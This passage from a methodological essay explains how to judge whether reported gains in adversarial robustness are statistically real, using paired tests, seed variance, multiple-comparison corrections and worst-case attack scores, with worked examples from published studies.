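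| Targeted, adversarially trained | −0.0008 | 23,400 | 6,100 |
| Targeted, both defences | +0.0022 | 4,700 | 940 |

The 20% fall in untargeted CLEVER under adversarial training is the easiest change to establish. It takes about 250 separate samples, a sixteenth of the number needed for the 10% rise in the distilled model, partly because untargeted scores vary less relative to their mean. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues count that rise in the defences' favour. If the study has enough samples to support it, it has more than enough to support the fall, which is evidence against the defences.

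These numbers hold only if each published change is the true one. If the true change is half as large, the study needs four times as many samples. Because of rounding, the reported rise of 0.0002 could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.0003, so it could require anywhere from about 5,400 to 48,500 separate samples.

### Which method to use for per-sample scores

A paired t interval is the mean difference plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple is about 1.96 for many samples and 2.26 for ten samples. In the ten-sample example, the interval is 0.10 ± 0.09 for model B, which gained on every sample, and 0.10 ± 0.23 for model A, which gained on one. The method works well if the differences roughly follow a bell curve. It also works well if there are many differences, because the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve even if the values do not (the central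 limit theorem).

Researchers disagree about how many samples are enough. Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem for any test with a large number of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked such intervals on simulated yes-or-no scores with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. A shortfall of 2.5 points is tolerable in most comparisons, but the simulation did not include long-tailed scores like targeted CLEVER, which probably need far more than 100 samples.

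A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two models. The evaluator draws $n$ samples at random, with replacement, from the $n$ tested ones, keeping each sample's two scores together, and recalculates the difference. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form a 95% confidence interval. This also works for medians, low percentiles and areas under robustness curves, which have no simple formula for the uncertainty.

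Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for a plain average. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow in small tests, much like those based on the central limit theorem. The bootstrap can only redraw values that the evaluator has already seen, so if one input in 500 has an enormous CLEVER score and none of the 100 tested inputs does, resampling will not reveal it.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the order of the differences instead of their exact sizes. The evaluator drops the samples on which the models tie, ranks the remaining differences by absolute size, and compares the summed ranks of the gains with those of the losses. All ten differences for model B are gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, all ten would go in the same direction in 2 of 1,024 cases. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme when there is no real difference,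 is therefore 0.002. Model A has only one nonzero difference, so the test gives no evidence of a real difference for that model.

A single extreme input can't dominate this test, but it tests whether the differences are symmetric around zero, not whether the mean rose. The matching estimate is the pseudomedian, the median of the averages of all pairs of differences. If a defence lowers the score by 0.01 on 90 samples and raises it by 0.30 on the other ten, the mean rises by 0.021, with a $z$ of 2.2. The pseudomedian is −0.01, and the Wilcoxon test shows a fall, with a $z$ of about −6. Both results are correct, because they measure different things. An evaluator should decide whether the average change or the change on a typical sample matters before seeing the results, since in a case like this the choice of test determines the conclusion.

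Another Wilcoxon test, the rank-sum test, is meant for separate samples. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) uses it to compare a new defence with two RobustBench models on robust accuracy and on an adversarial hypervolume score. When scores come from the same images, the rank-sum test ignores the pairing and can easily miss a small gain that the signed-rank test would find.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library that runs several paired tests on a table with one row per sample and model. One of them, the sign-flip permutation test, still uses the mean but doesn't assume a bell curve. It gives each paired difference a random sign, recalculates the mean, and counts how often the result is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. For up to 12 samples, the library tries every combination of signs. On model B, the permutation test gives the same 2 in 1,024 as the Wilcoxon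 test.

### Robust accuracy and the gap between two leaderboard ranks

With robust accuracy, the paired difference on each sample is 1, 0 or −1. It is 0 whenever both models withstand the attack or both fail. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant samples, those on which exactly one model fails. If only model A withstands the attack on $b$ samples, and only model B on $c$ samples, then

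$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Two equally robust models should split the discordant samples about evenly. When there are few discordant samples, an exact calculation, like the one for a series of coin tosses, is safer than this formula. Chandrahas's library switches to the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25.

The third and fourth models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list have robust accuracies of 71.59% and 71.07%. On 10,000 test images, the gap of 0.52 percentage points amounts to 52 images. If we treat the results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.64 points and $z$ is 0.8. Both models faced the same images, though, and the paired result depends on how often they disagree:

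| Discordant images | Only the third-ranked model withstands | Only the fourth-ranked model withstands | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 326 | 274 | 2.1 |
| 1,500 | 776 | 724 | 1.3 |
| 4,090 | 2,071 | 2,019 | 0.8 |

The last row shows what we would expect if the models' failures were unrelated, and it matches the result for separate samples. The gap is significant only if the models disagree on fewer than about 700 images. It's hard to guess how many they disagree on, because they differ in architecture and one was trained on 300 million synthetic images, the other on 50 million. We can't calculate the number from the leaderboard's percentages, but anyone with both lists of failures could count it in seconds.

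The first two entries are only 0.61 points apart, but their order may be more reliable than that gap suggests. The second entry is the first entry's model with MeanSparse added, so the two share a trained network and probably fail on many of the same images. Their gap is significant if they disagree on fewer than about 970 images. In the top ten, eight of the nine gaps between neighbours are below one point. Only the gap of 1.51 points between second and third place would be significant if we treated the results as separate samples. All of these calculations leave out the uncertainty from retraining the models.

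#### Testing many pairs

The 5% level allows one false alarm in 20 comparisons of equally good models. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, counts 98 robust models on the same RobustBench list. They form 4,753 pairs, so about 240 pairs would appear to differ even if all 98 models were equally robust.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, applies it to 21 tests and accepts only p-values below 0.0024. Holm's method is less strict. It tests the p-values from smallest to largest, starting at the Bonferroni threshold and raising the threshold at each step, and stops at the first one that fails.

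Chandrahas used Holm's method to re-analyse the published accuracies of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. Each had a $z$ between 2.2 and 2.4, which would have been significant in an uncorrected 5% test. Chandrahas did not have the models' answers to individual questions, so he had to treat the results as separate samples. He points out that a paired test would probably have confirmed some of these gaps.

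The correction should cover every comparison the evaluator made, including unreported ones. A single comparison planned before the evaluator saw any data needs no correction.

### When samples are not independent

The device study's test set has about 47,700 inputs. At the speed Siedel and colleagues measured for small images, calculating CLEVER for all of them would take more than ten weeks per model, so Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues probably used a subset or settings that need less computation.

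If they did use all 47,700 inputs and the inputs were independent, the standard error of the 0.0021 rise would be about 0.0002, even without pairing. The $z$ would then be about 9.7, which is very strong evidence of a real difference.

But the inputs come from only 45 devices, about 1,060 from each, in the order in which the researchers recorded them. Inputs from one device share the same chips and often the same temperature, so their scores may resemble each other. A second input from the same device then adds less information than an input from a new one. With $m$ inputs per device and a correlation $c$ between scores from the same device, the effective number of independent samples is

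$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,c}$$

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues do not publish this correlation. Even small values make a large difference:

| Assumed within-device correlation | Effective number of samples | $z$ for the rise of 0.0021 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47,700 | 9.7 |
| 0.01 | 4,100 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 450 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 0.4 |

The rise stops being significant once the correlation reaches about 0.022. More inputs from the same devices would hardly help, because the effective number of inputs cannot exceed $45/c$, where $c$ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 450.

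The accuracy figures suggest that the within-device correlation is above zero. The baseline classifies 96% of inputs correctly overall, but only 80% for one device. That difference alone produces a within-device correlation of about 0.014 in classification correctness. The correlation in CLEVER scores could be higher or lower.

Pairing could make the difference statistically significant. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the $z$ of 0.9 rises to about 2.0, provided that the within-device correlation of the paired differences is also 0.1. That correlation could be near zero if distillation helps by a similar amount on every device, or higher if it helps on some devices and hurts on others.

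There is also a case for ignoring the variation between devices, since the network can identify only these 45. If the claim is that distillation raised the score on this particular fleet, the devices are not a sample from a larger population, and only the variation within each device matters. Inputs recorded close together in time may still resemble each other, but the evidence would be much stronger than a $z$ of 0.9. If the claim is that distillation helps device identification in general, the 45 devices are the sample, and it is a small one. We can't tell from the published table which calculation holds, because it includes neither the number of samples nor any scores by device.

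Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within groups of samples. For paired differences $d$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{devices}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\text{in device}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference. If the deviations within a device all have the same sign, their sum is large and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, they largely cancel out. Miller tried the single-model version on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and got a standard error 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. All those questions were therefore worth about as much as 1,030 independent ones.

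For the device study, a simpler method is to average the paired differences within each device and calculate a t interval from the 45 averages. An evaluator can also bootstrap whole devices instead of single inputs, which Chandrahas's library supports. None of these methods is dependable with very few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered intervals were also too narrow in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage.

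Evaluators can easily create dependence between attempts by accident. For example, an evaluator who attacks each of 100 pictures once for each of nine wrong classes makes 900 attempts on only 100 independent pictures.

### What common sample sizes can detect

The sample-size formula also works in reverse, to find the smallest true difference that a study is likely to detect. The values below assume independent samples, 80% power and the 5% level. For CLEVER, they use the standard deviations of the baseline and the distilled model, with the difference as a share of the baseline's mean in brackets:

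| Comparison | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy near 50%, separate samples | 20 points | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Robust accuracy, same samples, 15% discordant | 11 points | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Robust accuracy, same samples, 6% discordant | none | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Targeted CLEVER, separate samples | 0.0133 (61%) | 0.0042 (19%) | 0.0013 (6%) |
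| Targeted CLEVER, same samples, $r=0.8$ | 0.0061 (28%) | 0.0019 (9%) | 0.0006 (3%) |

One entry is "none" because two models that disagree on 6% of samples can't differ by more than six points, and 100 samples are too few to detect even that with 80% power.

Many recent studies are closer to the left of this table than to the right, especially those on adversarial purification. This defence uses a generative model to remove perturbations from an input before the classifier sees it, so attacking it takes a lot of computation. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an attack with 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients at each step, so each image required 4,000 gradient calculations through the whole defence. They tested 512 random images from each dataset. *NADD* (2026) also used 512 images, and *MANI-Pure* (2025) used 512 from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet.

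With 512 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval for one model is about ±4.3 points, and the smallest detectable difference between two models tested on separate samples is nearly nine points. If both models are tested on the same images and their results differ on 15% of them, the smallest detectable difference is just under five points.

Some of the gaps in Dou and colleagues' results are well above this limit, and others are far below it. On SVHN, a set of photos of house numbers, their best model had a robust accuracy of 55.90% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, against 47.90% for ADBM, an earlier purification method. If both figures come from 512 images, $z$ is 2.6 even without pairing. Without the final fine-tuning, their defence scored 46.57% under the same attacks, 1.33 points below ADBM, but it scored 0.68 points above ADBM under $\ell_2$ attacks. On 512 images, those gaps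 are about seven images and about three or four images. By McNemar's exact test, a lead of seven images is significant only if the two models' results differ on nine images or fewer.

Dou and colleagues average their results over five random seeds. Whether that helps depends on what the seeds change. Purification is random, so the same image may survive an attack in one run and not in the next. Miller splits the variance of an average over $n$ samples, each run $K$ times, into two parts:

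$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{samples}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{samples}}$ comes from differences between samples, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ comes from differences between repeated runs on the same sample. If the five seeds change only the noise, they reduce only the $V_{\text{runs}}$ part. If each seed also draws new images, the test covers up to 2,560 images and the standard error of a difference drops to about 1.4 points. A gap of 1.33 points would still be smaller than one standard error.

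*NADD* justifies its subset by citing earlier findings that results on such a subset don't differ significantly from results on the full test set. This is weak reassurance, because a score on 512 images has a standard error of about two points. A three-point deviation from the full result would not be significant, but it would be larger than many of the gains that papers report. The better argument for the subset is that it is fixed, so if other researchers test their defences on the same 512 images and publish the outcome for each one, anyone can make a paired comparison.

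*Keep It Real* (2025), a study of attacks on purification, includes even smaller tests, with one attack on 100 images and another on 64 images that the defended model had classified correctly. The attack on 64 images took two days on two high-end graphics processors and left a robust accuracy of 14.1%, or nine images. For such small counts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and still has some width when a model passes or fails on every sample. Here it runs from 8% to 25%. That is precise enough to show that the attack broke the defence on most of these images, but a test on 64 images could detect a rival defence's improvement only if it were large.

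## Training runs, attack runs and picking the best result

A large paired test can show that one trained network is more robust than another. Papers usually claim more broadly that a training method produces more robust networks. To support that claim, researchers have to train several networks with each method, because even networks trained the same way differ in robustness.

Training runs of the same model differ because training involves random choices. The seed fixes the network's initial weights, the order of the training samples and, in adversarial training, the random starting points of the attacks. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues published one set of scores for each of their four models. Those scores describe four particular networks, and a second distilled network trained with a different seed might have scored higher or lower.

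### Why more samples cannot replace training runs

Suppose researchers train $R$ networks with one method and test all of them on the same $n$ samples. The variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{train}}}{R} + \frac{V_{\text{samples}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{mixed}}}{R\,n}$$

$V_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between the scores that the networks would get on unlimited samples. $V_{\text{samples}}$ comes from samples that are easy or hard for every network, and $V_{\text{mixed}}$ comes from samples that are easy for one network and hard for another. As $n$ grows, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but $V_{\text{train}}/R$ stays the same. Researchers can't estimate $V_{\text{train}}$ from only one network.

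Testing two methods on the same samples removes most of $V_{\text{samples}}$ from the difference between them. It does not remove $V_{\text{train}}$, because each method has its own training runs. For illustration, suppose that robust accuracy has a standard deviation of half a percentage point across training runs for both methods, and that their networks disagree on 15% of images. The standard error of the difference, in percentage points, is then:

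| Training runs per method | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The lower rows are slightly pessimistic, since some of the disagreements would average out over several runs.

With one training run per method, a difference below about 1.4 points is not significant even with a million test images. Training four more networks per method helps more than testing on 100 times as many images. But with 1,000 images, most of the uncertainty is sampling error, so extra training runs hardly help.

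If two trained networks differ by one point on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.39 points and $z$ is 2.6, so one network is very probably more robust than the other. But $z$ is only 1.2 when the same gap is used to compare the two training methods with one run each, so the evidence that one method is better is much weaker.

### Ten seeds and a verifier

The size of $V_{\text{train}}$ depends on the score and the kind of training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a very large value for certified robustness. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to recognise frost in NASA pictures of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars.

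They then ran α,β-CROWN, a program that tries to prove robustness, on the first 100 test images for every network. The program calculates bounds on the network's outputs over all changes to an image within an $\ell_\infty$ budget and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. An image counted as certified if the program proved within five minutes that no such change alters the prediction.

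| Images | Budget | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between two halves of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.42 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
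| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.46 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.58 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on Mars. The comparison with robustness is a little unfair, because stopping training at the same accuracy for every network keeps the accuracies close together.

The last column shows how much of the spread would remain with more images. Le and Cao counted the certified images separately in the first 50 and the last 50, then correlated the two counts across the ten networks. On MNIST the two counts are almost perfectly correlated, so the spread comes from the networks and testing more images would not reduce it. On Mars at a budget of 0.0006, the correlation of 0.31 implies that about half of the variance comes from the small number of images. The standard deviation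 due to the seed alone would be about 4 points instead of 5.9.

Le and Cao compared these deviations with the largest gain in each of 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026, none of which reported confidence intervals. These gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. All are smaller than 11.8 points, the highest deviation on Mars, and far smaller than 28.9. Le and Cao concluded that results in this field are probably unconvincing.

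### Does the warning apply to robust training?

If a paper trains one network per method, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as that of a single network's score across seeds. A gain is then significant only if it exceeds about 2.8 times the single-network standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 6 points, which is typical of the Mars networks, two single runs would have to differ by about 17 points, and none of the 11 gains is close to that large.

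But there are good reasons to doubt that the networks in those papers vary as much as Le and Cao's.

Le and Cao chose budgets at which the certified share changes quickly. On MNIST, it falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the budget. If the largest budgets two networks can withstand differ by 0.001, or 14% of the chosen budget, their certified shares would therefore differ by about 30 points. That 14% difference is still substantial, but much less dramatic than a gap of 28.9 points sounds. At a budget where nearly all images are certified, or nearly none, the same networks' shares would hardly differ.

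Le and Cao also used ordinary training, whereas most of the surveyed papers train or design networks to be robust and easy to verify. On an ordinary network, a missing certificate may reflect the verifier's limits. Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_\infty$ attack had to change images by 0.16 on average to fool an undefended MNIST network, more than 20 times the budget of 0.007. The networks and attack goals differ, but the gap suggests that many uncertified images had no adversarial example within the budget and that α,β-CROWN ran out of time. Le and Cao do not publish the number of timeouts. The seed may have changed how easy the networks were to verify more than how robust they were.

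The Mars result is also weaker than the highest deviation implies. Le and Cao tested whether the true deviation exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest gain in the survey, and got a p-value of 0.046. They used the highest of six deviations, and the other five are 6.3 points or lower. A Bonferroni correction for six budgets raises the p-value to 0.27.

#### Five seeds for smoothed classifiers

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) found much less variation in networks trained for robustness. Their paper, *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, introduced CAT-RS, the randomised smoothing method that Sun and colleagues later used as a benchmark. Their main results come from one training run per method, but they repeated some experiments with five seeds. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the average certified radius was at most 0.4% of the mean for all seven methods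 they compared.

It was larger on CIFAR-10. The five-seed results below use 2,000 test images and smoothing noise of $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Method | One run, full test set | Mean of five runs, 2,000 images | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.525 | 0.5406 | 0.0109 |
| Stability training | 0.531 | 0.5254 | 0.0209 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.7009 | 0.0145 |
| MACER | 0.691 | 0.6698 | 0.0045 |
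| Consistency | 0.720 | 0.7170 | 0.0034 |
| SmoothMix | 0.737 | 0.7362 | 0.0063 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 0.7525 | 0.0028 |

Jeong and colleagues concluded that the average certified radius is stable across runs and that their improvements are significant. This holds for their main comparison, where CAT-RS leads SmoothMix by 0.0163, more than five times the standard error of that difference.

The lower half of the ranking is less stable. MACER is 1% ahead of SmoothAdv in the single runs, but SmoothAdv is 4.6% ahead in the five-run averages. Stability training is also ahead of Gaussian training in the single runs but behind it in the averages. The seeds may not be the only reason, because the two columns use different sets of images and Jeong and colleagues took some earlier models from other researchers. SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to smoothed classifiers, and its deviation of 2.1%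 shows that results from adversarial training can vary by as much as many published gains.

We can convert these deviations to percentage points to compare them with the gains in Le and Cao's survey. The average certified radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy, which here extends to a radius of about 1.9. A deviation of 0.0209 in the area therefore corresponds to 1.1 points of certified accuracy, averaged over all radii, and 0.0028 corresponds to 0.15 points. With the least stable method, two single runs would then have to differ by about 3 points, and with the most stable, by about 0.4 points. Nine of the survey's 11 gains exceed 3 points.

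This conversion probably understates the variation at any one radius, because a network that gains at small radii and loses at large ones can keep the same area under its curve. The average certified radius has other faults as a robustness measure, and most of the surveyed papers used different methods. But the evidence from smoothed classifiers does not support extending Le and Cao's warning to the whole field. It suggests that a lead of 0.003 in average certified radius, like that of Sun and colleagues' method over CAT-RS at $\sigma = 0.5$, is too small to establish from one run of each method.

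### Repeating the attack

Some papers report a mean and a deviation over several runs without stating what was repeated. Repeating the attack on one trained network takes much less compute than training new networks, and it usually gives a very small deviation.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, ran nine attacks three times each on eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and an undefended one. Without any added defence, the reported spread in robust accuracy across runs was at most 0.10, and at most 0.02 for AutoAttack. They label these values variances but discuss them in percent, as if they were standard deviations. If they are standard deviations in percentage points, 0.10 is about ten of the 10,000 test images. If they are variances, the largest standard deviation is about 0.3 points.

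In either case, the figures measure only the randomness of the attacks. They don't show how much robust accuracy would change if someone retrained the networks, so a half-point difference between two networks can be much larger than the attack noise and still be within the variation between training seeds.

Close agreement between runs doesn't show that an attack is strong. On one of the networks, the Square attack, which uses only the model's outputs, left a robust accuracy of 77.71% with a spread of 0.09. PGD left 46.97% on the same network, so the Square attack consistently missed many adversarial examples.

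Repeated runs matter more when the defence itself is random. When Wu and colleagues also added random noise to each input before classification, the spread for the adversarially trained networks rose to as much as 0.29.

### How many training runs

With $R$ training runs whose scores have a mean $\bar z$ and a standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the method's average score is

$$\bar z \pm t_{R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}$$

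The multiplier $t_{R-1}$ is large for few runs because three or four scores give only a rough idea of the standard deviation. The widths below are in units of that deviation. The last column assumes that both methods have the same number of runs and the same true deviation:

| Runs per method | One method's average | Difference between two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.5 | ±2.3 |
| 4 | ±1.6 | ±1.7 |
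| 5 | ±1.2 | ±1.5 |
| 10 | ±0.7 | ±0.9 |

The range "mean ± standard deviation over three runs" is less than half as wide as the 95% confidence interval for the mean. Five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about two standard deviations. Detecting a gain of one standard deviation as reliably takes about 17 runs per method.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, calculate intervals of this kind for a small classifier that removes malicious sentences from text before an AI agent reads it. They trained the basic classifier with four seeds and each adversarially trained version with three. They trained one group of these versions on malicious sentences whose numerical representations they had shifted, and another on paraphrases written by a language model. When both groups had the same proportion of adversarial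 data, attacks on one benchmark succeeded 6.64% of the time against the first and 6.58% against the second. If the standard deviation across three seeds were one percentage point, each of these averages would have an interval of ±2.5 points, which is far too wide to rank them.

The deviation between runs also depends on which parts of the process the seeds change. Liu and colleagues started every adversarial training run from the same basic classifier and reused one set of paraphrases, so their three seeds measure only the variation from the final stage of training. The deviation would probably have been larger if they had trained a new basic classifier and generated new paraphrases for each run.

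### Picking the best run

Researchers who train several networks may be tempted to publish the best one, which raises the reported score without improving the method. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the method's mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. For stability training in Jeong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the best of five runs would exceed the mean by 0.024 on average, or 4.6%, which is more than CAT-RS's lead over SmoothMix.

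The bias is worst when researchers compare the best of several runs of their own method with a single run of a competitor's. Giving both methods the same number of runs reduces the bias, but the comparison still favours the method whose results vary more.

Picking the best network can be reasonable for someone who wants to use it. Le and Cao object that this tunes the seed on the test results, and that a seed that scores well by luck may not do so again. Their data support the second objection only in part. On MNIST, networks that did well on one half of the images did equally well on the other. On Mars at a budget of 0.0006, a network ten points above average on the first half would be expected to be only about three points above on the second. That estimate is rough, because with ten networks the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

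Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the network on one set of samples and reporting its score on another. The new score is a fair estimate for that network, no matter how many others they rejected. But it doesn't measure the method's average score. To estimate that, they need the scores of all training runs, including the failures.

#### Checkpoints and settings

Researchers can also choose among networks saved at different points in a single training run. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on new samples often peaks before the end and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training samples continues to rise. Stopping early can therefore produce a better network. But if researchers choose the stopping point by its score on the test set, part of that score is due to luck. And if they stop their own method at its peak but train the baseline to the end, part of the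 apparent gain comes from the stopping rule.

Stopping rules may also explain part of the variation that Le and Cao attribute to the seed. With some seeds, the network probably reached the required accuracy sooner than with others, so the networks may have trained for different lengths of time.

Tuning can matter more than the seed. CAT-RS has a setting $\lambda$ that controls how strongly training favours robustness on easy samples. On MNIST with $\sigma = 1.0$, Jeong and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and of the corresponding setting for SmoothMix:

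| CAT-RS setting | Average certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.808 |
| 0.5 | 1.819 |
| 1 | 1.831 |
| 2 | 1.816 |
| 4 | 1.777 |

CAT-RS beats SmoothMix's best score of 1.820 only at $\lambda = 1$, the value Jeong and colleagues used in their main MNIST results. The lead of 0.011 is several times the seed deviation of about 0.002, so one lucky training run doesn't explain it, but halving or doubling $\lambda$ would have erased it. In their favour, they used the same value for all noise levels on MNIST and on a second dataset, and the comparison uses SmoothMix's best setting. A stricter test would choose both settings on separate validation images.

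Liu and colleagues tried nine proportions of adversarial training data, and their charts connect only those that no other proportion beats on both usefulness and resistance to attack. This selection favours lucky results, so the line probably shows better results than a new user would get. They recommend choosing the proportion using validation data from the intended application.

#### Repeated attempts in the device study

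Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues needed several attempts to train the model with both defences. Discarding attempts that fail to produce a working network is less of a problem than discarding those with low robustness scores. But the published scores still come from a successful attempt, and someone who repeats the procedure once may get a much worse network. Unstable training is also a reason to expect large differences between working networks.

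We can't tell from the published scores how large those differences are. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues made their code, data and models public, so other researchers could train each model with five or ten seeds. Until someone does, the 10% rise in targeted CLEVER applies only to the two networks compared, even if a large test confirms it.

### Twelve chances to find an improvement

The metrics table in the device study has four scores for each of three defended models, which makes 12 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the defences had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be

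$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$$

About half of those false results would show a model getting worse. The chance of at least one false improvement is 26%. The real comparisons share a baseline and probably the same inputs, so they are not independent. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one false result, but makes it more likely that several appear together.

A Bonferroni correction remains valid when the comparisons are related. For 12 comparisons, it lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042, so $z$ must exceed 2.87. A study would then need about 1,500 paired samples instead of 850 to detect the distilled model's rise in targeted CLEVER with 80% power, still assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the models' scores.

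No correction can help if researchers decide which changes count as improvements after seeing the results. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues counted the rise in loss sensitivity as an improvement, although they explain in the journal version that a smaller value suggests a more robust model. In their list of contributions, they name this metric and empirical robustness, which also rose, but not CLEVER.

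There is no sign that they did this deliberately, and anyone can check the full table. But the summary includes only the two metrics that went up.

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing a main score before they run the test, along with which direction counts as better, the models to compare, the perturbation budget and the test samples. They can still report the other scores as secondary results that might suggest a new experiment. For the device study, a natural main score would be the share of inputs on which any attack within a fixed budget makes a rogue device pass as the target, because the researchers proposed using that kind of share to decide whether to accept a device.

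### Counting wins

The device study claims that the model with both defences did best in seven of eight working attacks. This is correct if that model is compared only with the baseline. Among all four models, it has the lowest attack success rate in four attacks by the journal's figures, and in three by the preprint's.

Coming first on three or four of eight attacks is weaker evidence of a real improvement than beating the baseline on seven. If four equally good models were tested on eight independent attacks, a given model would come first on at least three about 32% of the time, and on at least four about 11% of the time. A model would beat an equally good baseline on at least seven of the eight only 3.5% of the time, or 7% if we also count equally lopsided results in the baseline's favour.

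Even these probabilities make the count look more informative than it is. FGSM, BIM, PGD and the momentum method all follow the same gradient, so a defence that stops one will often stop the others. The count also gives a lead of 0.0001 under one attack the same weight as a fall of 76 percentage points under PGD, although that fall is much better evidence for the defences than any number of narrow wins.

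### The worst case for each sample

An evaluator can combine attacks instead of counting them, as AutoAttack does, and report worst-case robust accuracy, the share of samples on which every attack fails. This gives one score per model, so nobody can later choose the attack that makes a model look best. It is also closer to how an attacker would behave, since one who can check the result will keep trying until something works.

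Wu and colleagues calculated the worst-case accuracy across their nine attacks. For seven of the eight adversarially trained networks, it was within 0.05 points of the AutoAttack result. For the eighth, robust accuracy was 46.97% under the strongest single attack and 47.29% under AutoAttack, but the worst-case accuracy was only 38.81%. Different attacks had succeeded on different images, so even the lowest single result was eight points too high.

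The worst case can also change the size of a gain. Wu and colleagues proposed Hedge Defense, which alters each input before classification by attacking all classes at once. The idea is that this pushes the input away from wrong classes more than from the right one. They compared it with simply adding random noise. The results for the best network in their test are:

| Evaluation | No added defence | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
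|---|---|---|---|
| Square attack | 71.76% | 77.58% | 83.30% |
| AutoAttack | 66.16% | 67.76% | 72.66% |
| Worst case over nine attacks | 66.15% | 66.24% | 68.61% |

Random noise seems to add 5.8 points under the Square attack and 1.6 under AutoAttack, but less than 0.1 in the worst case. Hedge Defense adds 11.5 points under the Square attack and about 2.5 in the worst case. Even the 2.5-point gain may be an overestimate, because the attacks in these tests targeted the network without accounting for the added defence.

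For a random defence, the worst-case score depends on the number of attempts. The defence draws fresh noise for each of the nine attacks, so an image that survives 90% of the time on each attempt would survive all nine only 39% of the time if the attempts were independent. Requiring an image to survive all nine is appropriate if a real attacker can try nine times, but too strict if the attacker gets only one. An evaluator should give every model the same number of attempts and publish that number.

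The same calculation could change the result of the device study. Against the model with both defences, the momentum method succeeded in 18% of attempts, FGSM and BIM in 16% each and PGD in 12%. Trying all four would still give 18% if the attacks always succeeded on the same inputs, but 62% if they never did, which is above the 50% at which the researchers would accept a device. The true value is probably much closer to 18% because the four attacks are so similar, but confirming this would require the results for each input.

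## Small differences in attack success rates of language models

Language models add a complication because the same model may refuse a harmful request the first time and answer it the second. It writes its answer piece by piece and chooses each piece partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are.

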